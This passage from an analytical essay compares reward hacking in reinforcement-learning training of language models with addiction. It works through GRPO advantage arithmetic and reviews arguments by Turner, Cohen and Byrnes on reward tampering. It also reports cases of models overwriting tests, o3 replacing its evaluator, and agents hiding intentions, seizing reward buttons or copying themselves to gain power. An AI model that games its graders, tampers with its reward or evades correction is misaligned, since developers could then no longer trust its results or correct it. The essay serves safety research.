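Suppose a coding task is too hard for the model. In seven of eight attempts, the model tries to repair the code and fails the tests. In the eighth, it overwrites the tests so that they always pass, and the grader gives it a score of 1. The group's mean score is 0.125, and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. The hack's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.65. Each honest attempt has an advantage of about −0.38.

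The update makes hacking more likely, so the next group may contain more hacks. The table assumes that every hack passes and every honest attempt fails. Its last column gives the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick proved that this is also the strength of the group's push towards passing attempts and away from failing ones.

| Hacks in the group | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each honest attempt | Strength of the group's push |
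|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

As hacking spreads, the advantage of each hack falls, but the group's total push toward hacking is as strong with seven hacks as with one. With seven, the update pushes hardest against the only attempt that tried to repair the code.

When all eight attempts hack, their rewards all equal the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula would divide by zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that developers avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator or skipping the group. Either way, every advantage is 0 and the learning signal disappears. Groups with identical rewards are common even without hacking. Bay and Yearick estimated that, in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of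 eight would have all attempts pass or all fail.

So subtracting the mean can cancel this learning signal, unlike D in Redish's model. A hack raises the score before the program subtracts the mean, so the mean rises too. If every hack scored 1.025 instead of 1, the advantage in a group of eight hacks would still be 0. Redish's drug adds its 0.025 after the subtraction, so the drug's value grows with every dose.

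But the habit remains, because an advantage of 0 means only that this group no longer strengthens hacking. If the developers included the penalty for drifting, it might slowly pull the model back towards its original behaviour. Otherwise, only training on other groups could change the habit.

Correcting the grader might not remove the habit. Suppose the developers protect the tests so that hacks score 0, and the model can now repair the code. If one attempt in eight is an honest repair, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the habit begins to reverse. But if all eight attempts are hacks, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the correction. A model that hacks 99% of the time would produce at least one honest attempt in only about 8% of groups of eight (1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 0.08). At 99.9%, the figure falls to 0.8%.

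By the same calculation, a model that has just begun to hack, and does so in 1% of attempts, will hack in only about 8% of groups. Over 100 groups, though, at least one hack is almost certain, and if the other attempts in its group fail, that hack will receive the full advantage of 2.65.

A hack can also gain strength on tasks the model can solve. If four attempts repair the code, one hacks and three fail, all five passing attempts have an advantage of about 0.77. The grader rewards them equally, so training strengthens the hack as much as each real repair.

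*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. A new hack on a hard task appears in such a group. Without the division, the lone hack's advantage would be 0.875, and the group's push would be 0.11, less than half that of an evenly split group. With the division, the group's push is about two-thirds that of an evenly split group. In the paper's experiments, on a small model learning school mathematics, variants like this made little difference to accuracy over 80 updates. The experiments did not measure hacking.

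*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another distortion. When every attempt in a group passes, that group contributes nothing to training, so for a very easy task, estimates of the advantage of passing from the remaining groups are too high. A hard task counts as easy here if a hack reliably passes it.

### Comparing the features

In language-model training, an agent can clearly get the signal without the event it stands for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shortcuts that office agents commonly take, such as creating an empty spreadsheet to pass a check that the file exists, or replying "Done" without doing anything. In these cases the grader works as designed but checks too little. When o3 replaced its evaluator, it did something closer to what a drug does.

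GRPO with a pass-or-fail grader does not produce an error that prediction cannot cancel. To create one, an agent would have to change the training program itself so that it raised the advantage after subtracting the mean.

In mammals, the strength of a cue varies with internal state, and current training partly shares this feature. With the same weights, a model might respond to the same bug report with an honest repair after one set of instructions and a hack after another, so the earlier text acts somewhat like κ. But the training recipe gives the model nothing like hunger, a need that builds up until a reward relieves it. Unless the agent has a memory, each new conversation also starts from the same weights with none of the previous text. The recipe does not establish whether anything inside a model functions as κ.

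The evidence that language models have several controllers is also partial. GRPO learns no separate value estimates, and one network writes both the reasoning and the final answer. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 and wrote 48, so one network can produce conflicting calculated and memorised responses. This conflict is weaker evidence than the evidence for separate systems in animals.

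Current training only partly involves lifelong learning from self-chosen experience. A model in training learns from its own behaviour, so once it starts to hack, it produces more of the experience that made it hack. But it doesn't choose its tasks, so it can't seek out weak graders the way a drug user seeks out a dealer, or avoid them the way people stay away from a drug. It can still decline to use the hack. Its learning also normally ends when developers release it.

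Developers can miss reward hacking even when they control the training tasks. In LEGO-RL, researchers can examine individual attempts to diagnose failures. But if they selected tasks only by pass rate, a task that the model always hacked would look too easy to be useful. They might drop it without noticing the hack, and the model would keep the habit.

Current training partly shares steep discounting. Within an attempt the discounting is absent, because GRPO gives every token the same advantage. If credit instead fell by 1% with each token, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive only about 0.7% as much as the last. Training also has no counterpart to the woman who resolves at breakfast not to drink and changes her mind at 8 p.m. But consequences that appear after grading have no effect on the update. A repair that passes today's tests and breaks the software next month counts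 as a complete success, so the result can resemble extreme impatience.

Another reason the standard method can favour quick successes is that it averages each attempt's contribution over the attempt's length. With equal advantages, each token in a passing 100-token answer is reinforced ten times as strongly as each token in a passing 1,000-token answer. Hacks can be short, as o3's minimal program was. Some developers remove this averaging to avoid the bias.

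Training, like evolution, relies on proxies set before anyone knows how an agent will exploit them. Unlike evolution, developers can revise a grader within days if they notice a problem, so current training only partly shares mammals' vulnerability to fixed proxies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends checking a result's format, content and meaning instead of relying on one test. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) included safeguards against reward hacking when it trained a coding model with about 6,000 examples. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. The increase shows that training can work with safeguards in place, but not how much hacking they prevented.

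Current training fully shares the feature that learned changes outlast exposure to the reward. For example, o3 cheated in METR's evaluations even though the evaluations offered no reward. A stored model's weights don't change with disuse, so its learning doesn't fade as an animal's can. But its learning also doesn't strengthen during a month without reward, whereas craving can grow during a month without a drug. A lasting tendency to hack is therefore not by itself evidence of anything like sensitization.

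### What would bring training closer to addiction

The comparison would become much closer if agents updated their weights during deployment. Suppose a customer-service agent receives a reward whenever a customer marks a problem as solved, and it discovers that some customers will do this before it has fixed anything if it asks politely. Continual updates would make it ask more often the next day, and developers might not review the change before it affected other customers. If the agent could also choose whom to serve, it might favour the people who agreed most readily, which would narrow its experience, as a drug user's choices can.

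Long-term memory could have some of the same effects without changing the weights. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that coding agents in commercial use have session memory and condense earlier text, features that simplified training loops often leave out. An agent might save a note about how to get past a weak check and use it in a later task. The note could also change how the agent responds to a familiar cue, much as a change in bodily state does in a mammal. But memory could also make some problems easier to correct, because developers can read or delete a note far more easily than they can find a habit in the weights.

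Learned graders would weaken the finding that the training signal can be cancelled. A learned grader is a second model that estimates how good an answer is, often after training on human ratings. Its scores can differ slightly, such as 0.90 and 0.91, so the attempts in a group seldom all score the same. If seven attempts score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the highest one has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it alone had passed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which score was higher.

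Tiny differences in score could therefore keep driving updates even when every attempt exploits the grader. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that the division can greatly overstate advantages, and that adjusting it could reduce the risk of reward hacking. This signal still differs from D because the advantages in a group always add up to 0, so an update can favour one hack over another but cannot strengthen all eight at once.

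Taking rewards from the world would change several features at once. Byrnes discusses a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, for agents that learn mainly from experience. The agents' rewards could come from measures such as profit, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would combine these measures to suit a user's goal, then adapt to how satisfied the user said they were. If the user wanted to get fitter, it might reward steps, sleep and a healthy heart rate.

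Byrnes replies that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. User feedback might expose a trick this simple. But if an agent also learned to influence the feedback, it could distort the process meant to correct its reward. This would be closer to a drug that changes the brain's learning system than to a hack that passes a fixed test.

An agent acting in the world also could not repeat the same day eight times and compare the results, so it would need another way to estimate what reward to expect, perhaps a learned value like the one in temporal-difference learning. That would make its training more like the brain's, though prediction could still cancel an ordinary reward.

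Byrnes also doubts that developers will always be able to correct their proxies. Now they can train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if they dislike the result. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate this and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. The proxy would then be almost as hard to revise as an inherited reward. This argument requires an agent with aims it would try to protect, and a tendency to produce high-scoring answers doesn't establish that an agent has such aims.

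| Feature | In current training | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A signal reachable without its event | Present | Graders that reliably check the event itself |
| An error that prediction cannot cancel | Absent with pass-or-fail grading | Access to the training program; learned graders would move part of the way |
| Cue strength that varies with internal state | Partial | Memory or needs that carry over between tasks |
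| Several controllers with separate values | Partial | Separate learned values that compete to choose actions |
| Lifelong learning from self-chosen experience | Partial | Weight updates during deployment |
| Steep discounting | Partial | Heavy discounting within tasks, or grading that includes later consequences |
| Proxies fixed before the hazard existed | Partial | Agents that can prevent or evade correction |
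| Changes that outlast exposure | Present | A reliable way to remove learned behaviour |

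## Whether training makes an agent pursue its reward

A coding agent that overwrites its tests may be aiming at a high score, or it may overwrite them only because training strengthened that habit. Nobody could tell the difference during training. But if the developers began computing the score from a different file, an agent aiming at the score would try to change that file, while an agent with the habit would keep overwriting tests that no longer counted.

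Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue their reward. The answer affects the comparison with addiction, because an agent that pursues its reward channel resembles a drug user more closely than one that has learned bad ways of doing its task.

### Why reward might not become a goal

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Turner was mainly discussing methods that adjust the policy directly, a family that includes GRPO. In these methods, the training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came before it. This works even if the agent does not represent the reward.

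Suppose a designer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing the button, because no press has strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed. Training does select for behaviour that earns reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin had stood in a blue room, the robot might as easily have learned to seek blue walls.

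An agent that never tampers with its reward never has the experience that would strengthen tampering. How much this protects against tampering depends on how often the agent would tamper by chance. A training run of 100 updates with 64 attempts each, like the one in *MLToolBench*, has 6,400 attempts. The chance that the agent tampers at least once during the run is about 0.6% if it tampers on average once in a million attempts, and nearly 100% if it tampers once in a thousand.

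Some learning methods provably find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action. A person who learned this way would have to try heroin. Most people never do, so they never learn to want it, however rewarding the first dose would have been.

Turner also thinks a capable agent might deliberately leave its reward button alone, as people refuse drugs they expect to change what they want. If the robot wants clean rooms and predicts that pressing the button would make it want presses instead, pressing is a bad way to get clean rooms. This argument assumes more than the argument from lack of experience does, because the robot must already have a goal, understand its own training and be able to avoid the button.

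In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose building in something similar. Their agent judges each plan by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from a plan to rewrite that function. The agent could still gain by feeding the function false readings, for instance by covering a camera.

Turner's argument has weak points. Strengthening one behaviour in a neural network can strengthen related ones, so a model rewarded for editing tests might become more likely to edit the grader without having done so in training. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this matters, because reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward if a model already produces it. And people do try heroin, often out of curiosity or because friends are taking it, and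 they can be drawn to the drug afterwards even if they weren't seeking reward the first time.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce agents that mainly pursue the reward signal. Reward hacking alone does not refute this. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass, which is consistent with Turner's 2022 argument.

### Why an agent might infer that reward is the goal

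Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that learns its goal from its observations. If its designers send a large reward because something in the world has pleased them, the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

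Cohen explains the argument with a magic box in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the agent as reward. The agent might suppose that its reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera sees, which he calls the proximal model. Both models fit everything that has happened so far.

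The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

Whether the test is worth doing depends on the agent's beliefs and how far ahead it looks. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent thinks the proximal model has a 10% chance of being right, and it must give up one step's reward to run the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can raise every later reward from 0.6 to 1. The expected gain over N later steps is 0.1 × 0.4 × N, or 0.04N, which exceeds the 0.6 it gives up when N is more than 15. So the test is not worth doing for an agent that cares only about its next five rewards, but an agent that cares about the next thousand can expect to gain 40.

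If the agent thought the proximal model had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, it would need to care about 1.5 billion future rewards. Cohen thinks a chess program would be in roughly this position, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that judges the game, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which is right. An agent that works in the world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

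The argument therefore assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no overwhelming bias towards the distal model, and would lose little by experimenting. It also assumes that the agent could gain enough power to secure its reward and could defeat people who tried to stop it. These last two assumptions affect how much harm the agent would do more than whether it would pursue reward.

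Designers might teach the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has marked it invalid. Enough such exceptions might make the distal model look much simpler than the proximal one, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

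The Hear This Idea interviewers also put Turner's argument to Cohen. He answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot know in advance what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward.

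People are an apparent counterexample, because evolution selected for reproductive success and few people pursue it as a goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can select only on the basis of situations that have actually occurred. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training program with a good model of the world could test an agent on imagined situations and correct it before those situations arose.

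The weakest step in Cohen's argument is the inference that an agent will want reward because it knows where reward comes from. A pharmacologist can know how heroin acts on the brain and not want to take it. A robot that wants clean rooms could likewise discover that its reward depends on a camera, and treat this as a fact about its training. Cohen's agent can't do this, because it is programmed to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The argument is strong for agents built that way, but weaker for an agent whose goals training has already fixed.

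With GRPO, the reward normally goes to the training program and not into the model's input. After the model is released, there may be no reward at all. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes an agent whose training has ended, which only chooses actions, from one that keeps learning, which also keeps revising what it is disposed to pursue. Cohen's argument applies best to agents that see their rewards and keep learning from them, like those Silver and Sutton propose.

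Even then, the agent would differ from an addicted person, who can believe that a drug is ruining their life and still want it. The agent would pursue the signal because its evidence and program favoured doing so.

### How a few presses could make a button wanted

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward button alignment*, describes a route that looks more like addiction. His agent is "brain-like", meaning it learns values as it goes and uses them, with a model of the world, to plan. The designers connect its reward to a button on a wall and press it a few times while the agent watches. Each reward comes just after the agent sees a press, so the sight of a press gains value.

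The rat's lever gained value in the same way. Once the agent values presses, it can plan how to get them, so it would not need millions of trials to become good at getting them. Byrnes notes that after one delicious meal he can find his way back to a restaurant, even if he has to book a table and work out which bus to take during roadworks.

Designers could then offer to press the button if the agent writes an app or earns a million dollars. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because a capable enough agent would seize the button and might wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering. He analyses it because other people may be tempted to try it.

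The method works only if the agent sees the button presses and already understands the world fairly well. Telling the agent about the button is not enough, just as people do not become addicted by hearing about a drug. The designers must also switch off any other rewards, such as one for satisfying curiosity, or keep them much smaller than the button's.

Byrnes thinks his argument is compatible with Turner's. Turner denies that every trained agent will want its reward button pressed, while Byrnes claims that designers can produce one that wants this. They could also avoid producing one by hiding the button. For example, they could pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as they restart the agent. The agent would never see a press, so it would come to value sending good emails, much as a hungry person finds swallowing food satisfying. Byrnes still thinks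 this plan would fail, because he expects the agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

An agent that wants its red reward button pressed does not necessarily want reward itself. Byrnes compares it to a hungry person, who wants to eat rather than to receive a reward signal. The agent might at first also want other red buttons pressed, but it would lose interest when no reward followed.

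The comparison with drugs fits how the agent acquires the desire better than it fits what happens later. Once the agent fully expects the reward from a press, δ falls to 0, as it does with food. Byrnes's account has no equivalent of D, the surge that prediction cannot cancel, and does not require sensitization.

The claim about "a few hits" is also stronger than the evidence on drugs supports, since most people who try heroin do not become addicted and most of Lenoir's rats preferred saccharin to cocaine. But those people and rats had alternatives. Byrnes's method removes the alternatives, so the agent is more like a rat in a cage with only a cocaine lever.

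### When a means becomes an end

Designers can also cause an agent to pursue the wrong thing by getting the reward itself wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that has learned only that she values vegetables will keep serving them.

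Philosophers and economists call health a terminal goal for Alice, because she wants it for its own sake, and vegetables an instrumental goal, because she wants them as a means to health. Marklund and colleagues show that mixing the two even slightly in a reward function can make it go badly wrong.

The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state has only a small probability, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. The agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step.

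Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The instrumental goal nevertheless has a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. If the value of the common state is 0, the instrumental goal's value is about 97. Now suppose the designers' proxy mixes some of this value into the reward:

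proxy reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

β is the share of value in the mixture. The table shows what happens as it grows.

| β | Proxy reward per step for full rounds | Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | True reward per step of the policy that maximises the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 100% | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

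The best policy under the proxy changes when β exceeds about 2%. At 3%, the instrumental goal yields only 1.94, compared with almost 100 for the terminal goal. But the agent can collect 1.94 at every step, while it can reach the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, changes the best policy in this way if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

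The mixture can come from the way developers learn rewards from human choices. People often choose an option for what they expect to follow from it, but a common method assumes they compare only the rewards within the sequences they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take the future into account, the method can learn the value function, apart from a constant, as in the last row of the table. With longer sequences, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

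Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it were rewarded for short periods in which a patient resisted washing their hands, it could get more reward by repeating these exercises forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

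The proof covers only the three-state example, and a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. But Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit but an agent can stay in or return to the states that lead to them.

A sign-tracking rat that nibbles the lever instead of waiting at the food dish also seems to treat a means as an end, but it still gets its food, and food is still what rewards it. If the food stopped coming, δ would be negative and the lever's learned value would fall. The agent at the instrumental goal gets its proxy reward at every step, so it has no negative δ to learn from. The mistake is in the reward itself, which the agent learns correctly.

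Lenoir's rats are a closer parallel when they drink saccharin, because sweetness, a sign of energy, has become a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists explain the hardwired desires for food and play in much the same way. Such rewards speed up learning because an animal does not have to wait to see how many offspring it has.

Developers reward progress for the same reason, but some ways of doing so are safer than others. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal. A method published the following year lets designers add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent loses the bonus when it moves away from the goal, so going in circles earns no extra reward.

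### An agent with nothing else to want

Under Byrnes's post, a commenter objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, and that a capable agent might similarly see its attraction to the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that people wish this because they have many innate drives and the drug appeals to only some of them, whereas his method removes the competing drives. He compares the result to depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal, except that the button would still appeal to the agent.

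The button would control such an agent's actions against its designers' purpose, but the agent would have no internal conflict because, like Frankfurt's wanton, it would have no reason to resist.

Byrnes's explanation is plausible for people, but conflict can arise without separate drives. The agent in Keramati and Gutkin's model has a single scale of reward and punishment, yet it can come to overvalue the movements that lead to a drug it has judged not worth taking. An agent with one kind of reward and hyperbolic discounting can also make a plan and later abandon it.

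Competing drives are also not enough to show that a reward has overridden an agent's own goal. A rat that is both hungry and thirsty has competing drives, but it has not resolved to ignore either one. Researchers would need to see the agent try to resist the reward and fail. For example, it might give up some reward to have someone lock the button away, then press the button anyway if the lock failed.

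Language models are better candidates for this kind of conflict than agents trained from scratch on one reward, because their earlier training can leave them with tendencies to be honest or to finish the task. Rewarding them for hacking may then work against those tendencies, though a tendency to be honest is not necessarily a goal the model would defend.

### Experiments that could separate the views

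These arguments apply to different kinds of agent, so more than one could be right. They still make predictions that experiments could contradict.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | The agent pursues the task or something that accompanied reward in training | After ordinary training, agents reliably give up the task to control the reward signal |
| Cohen and colleagues | A capable, far-sighted agent that can test its reward cheaply will try to control the signal | Such an agent learns that reward follows the signal and leaves the signal alone |
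| Byrnes | An agent that has seen a few presses wants more of them | Agents that saw the presses are no more drawn to the button than agents that did not |
| Marklund and colleagues | Agents stall at repeatable means when the end is hard to revisit | Agents with the same mixed reward move on to the end anyway |

Turner has proposed a demanding test of the first prediction. Given a choice between doing a task without reward and getting the reward without doing the task, agents would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and get it by interfering with the reward signal. The test excludes agents that were instructed to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

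Another experiment could distinguish wanting button presses from wanting reward. Researchers could train an agent with a visible button, then tell it that the button is disconnected and a lamp now triggers the reward. An agent that wants reward should switch to the lamp at once. An agent that wants presses should keep seeking them until several have gone unrewarded, and an agent that wants only to do its task should ignore both the button and the lamp. This resembles the spoiled-cheese test for habit in rats.

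The results would be harder to interpret if the agent were a language model. If it wrote that it was turning on the lamp "to get more reward", it might mean only that it was trying to do well, or it might be imitating stories about AI systems that seek reward. Experiments that show a language model its score have the same problem. A small agent trained from scratch has read no such stories, so its choices would be better evidence of the effect of reward alone.

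## Addiction-like behaviour in small reinforcement learning agents

In the video game Snake, a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. Each seed makes it longer, and the game ends when it hits a wall or its own body. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a "drug" that gave a larger reward than a seed but made the snake grow much more, which made the rest of the game harder. They wanted to know when an agent that learned the game from scratch would become addicted.

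### A drug in the game of Snake

A seed earned the agent 20 points and lengthened the snake by one cell, while a drug earned k times as many points and lengthened it by u cells. Behzadan and colleagues defined addictive behaviour as compulsively pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. In their analysis, the agent must value eating the drug more than eating a seed, even though the drug leaves it in a worse position.

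Let V be the value of the agent's position after eating a seed, measured in seeds, and let V/l be its value after eating the drug, where l is greater than 1. The agent prefers the drug if

k + γV/l > 1 + γV

which rearranges to

(k − 1)/γ > V(1 − 1/l)

The right-hand side is always less than V, and V cannot exceed the number of seeds that would fill the grid. On a grid n cells wide, with a snake that starts L cells long, that number is n² − L. The agent will therefore certainly prefer the drug if

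(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

Behzadan and colleagues also required k/u to be less than 1, so that the drug gives less reward than seeds for each cell of growth. A snake that filled the grid by eating seeds would then collect more reward than one that filled it by eating drugs.

Their grid was 8 cells wide and the snake started 4 cells long, so n² − L was 60. They set γ to 0.9 and ran three experiments.

| Experiment | k | u | (k − 1)/γ | k/u |
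|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug has no effect | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.56 | 0.75 |

The paper states that the strong drug met both conditions, but 5.56 is far below 60. To meet the first condition, k would have to exceed 55. Since u must be larger than k, a single drug would then fill almost the whole grid.

The agent could still have had good reason to eat the strong drug, because the condition ignores discounting and so is much stricter than necessary. With γ at 0.9, a snake that finds a seed every five steps values the rest of the game at only about 1.6 seeds, well below 5.56.

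The agents used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each state. After 22,000 iterations, the agents whose drug had no effect scored highest, while the others had levelled off at lower scores. In tests, the agents with an active drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

This is weak evidence of addiction. A snake with no preference would also eat about as many drugs as seeds. The drug also made the snake longer and harder to steer, which alone could explain the lower scores. A drug that caused growth but gave no reward would have tested this explanation, but none of the three experiments included one. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have settled on a mediocre policy that more exploration would have improved.

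Even an agent that met both conditions would only be maximising discounted reward, as Q-learning is designed to do, and the drug would be the best choice by that measure. Choosing it would be a mistake only if reward were counted without discounting. The agent could also learn to predict the drug's reward fully, so δ would fall to 0, whereas in Redish's model, which the experiment was meant to extend, it does not.

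### Optimal exploits and failures of learning

Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019) similarly argue in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects* that ignoring later harm is "formally optimal" for an agent that discounts the future steeply enough, so such an agent would not feel unable to stop. They therefore built a simulation in which the addictive choice earned less in the long run.

The agents could repeatedly collect a healthy reward of 1. After 50 steps, they could also reach an addictive reward of 10, which always led into a group of states where their actions had unpredictable results. Each step there reduced their total reward by 1.2 and leaving reduced it by 4, so a visit lost reward overall if it lasted more than five steps. The agents mixed habit and planning in different proportions, but with every mixture they soon settled almost exclusively on one of the two rewards. The simulation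 included no drug-like effect on learning. The planning system could make only 50 updates to its values at a time, while finding the best policy took about 5,000.

An exploit is optimal if no other behaviour would earn more of the reward that training maximises. Otherwise, it is a failure of learning, which a better learning method might correct. Developers can remove an optimal exploit only by changing the reward or blocking access to the exploit.

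*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small environments that test agents for safety problems. In one, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If it steps into a bucket, all the plants look watered, so it can earn the maximum reward by staying there instead of watering them.

In another environment, the agent loses a point at each step and earns 50 points for reaching the gold. It can drink whisky on the way for 5 points, but most of its actions are then random. Drinking is a bad choice if it delays the agent by more than five steps. Q-learning can still favour it, because it values the drunken state as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold. Methods that learn from the actions the agent actually takes next can account for the delay.

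The boat race is a borderline case of addiction-like behaviour. The agent earns 3 points whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction, and it can earn as much by shuttling back and forth over one arrow as by sailing laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train language models on a text version. The models learned to shuttle, earning about 22 points while making almost no progress around the track. But a larger model that completed laps without this training earned only about 24, so the trained models gave up very little reward by shuttling.

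A clearer failure of learning occurred in the island task, where most of the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game. GRPO strengthened this behaviour because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering for a long time, even though reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. A small bonus for more varied choices did not stop the models from drowning, and a larger one made their output incoherent.

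### The noisy TV

Some designers give agents an extra reward for curiosity, which helps when the task reward is hard to find. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what they would see next:

curiosity reward = −log p(next observation)

Here p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to its next observation. A new room is hard to predict at first, but the reward for seeing it shrinks as the agent learns what to expect. A TV that changes channel at random never becomes predictable. If it has 30 equally likely channels, even a perfect model assigns each one a probability of 1/30, so every change gives a reward of log 30, or about 3.4.

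Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the last one. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a TV and an action that changed the channel, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

The TV turned a useful reward into a distraction, but it resembles a drug only to a limited extent. The agent keeps receiving the curiosity reward because it cannot learn to predict what the TV will show. It can learn how much reward to expect, though, so the value it assigns to the TV levels off instead of rising with every viewing. Watching the TV might even be optimal, because the reward never stops.

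One remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at prediction, which it cannot do by watching a noisy TV. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that more experience can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world.

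Measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, so in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed a method that needs less. A fixed neural network turns each observation into a set of numbers, and the agent earns reward for errors in predicting those numbers. The same picture always produces the same numbers, so the target isn't random, but a noisy TV can still show new pictures. In a test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents using this method spent two to four times as long in the TV room as agents using another method. Their success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the others.

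### A reward with a ceiling

An endless reward can distract an agent, and limiting the reward does not always prevent this. Metoyer tested such a limit with agents rewarded for relieving artificial needs, and found that some stopped learning their task even though the distraction could give them only a small, fixed reward.

In the first task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640. In the second, KeyCorridor, the agent has to use a key to reach a ball.

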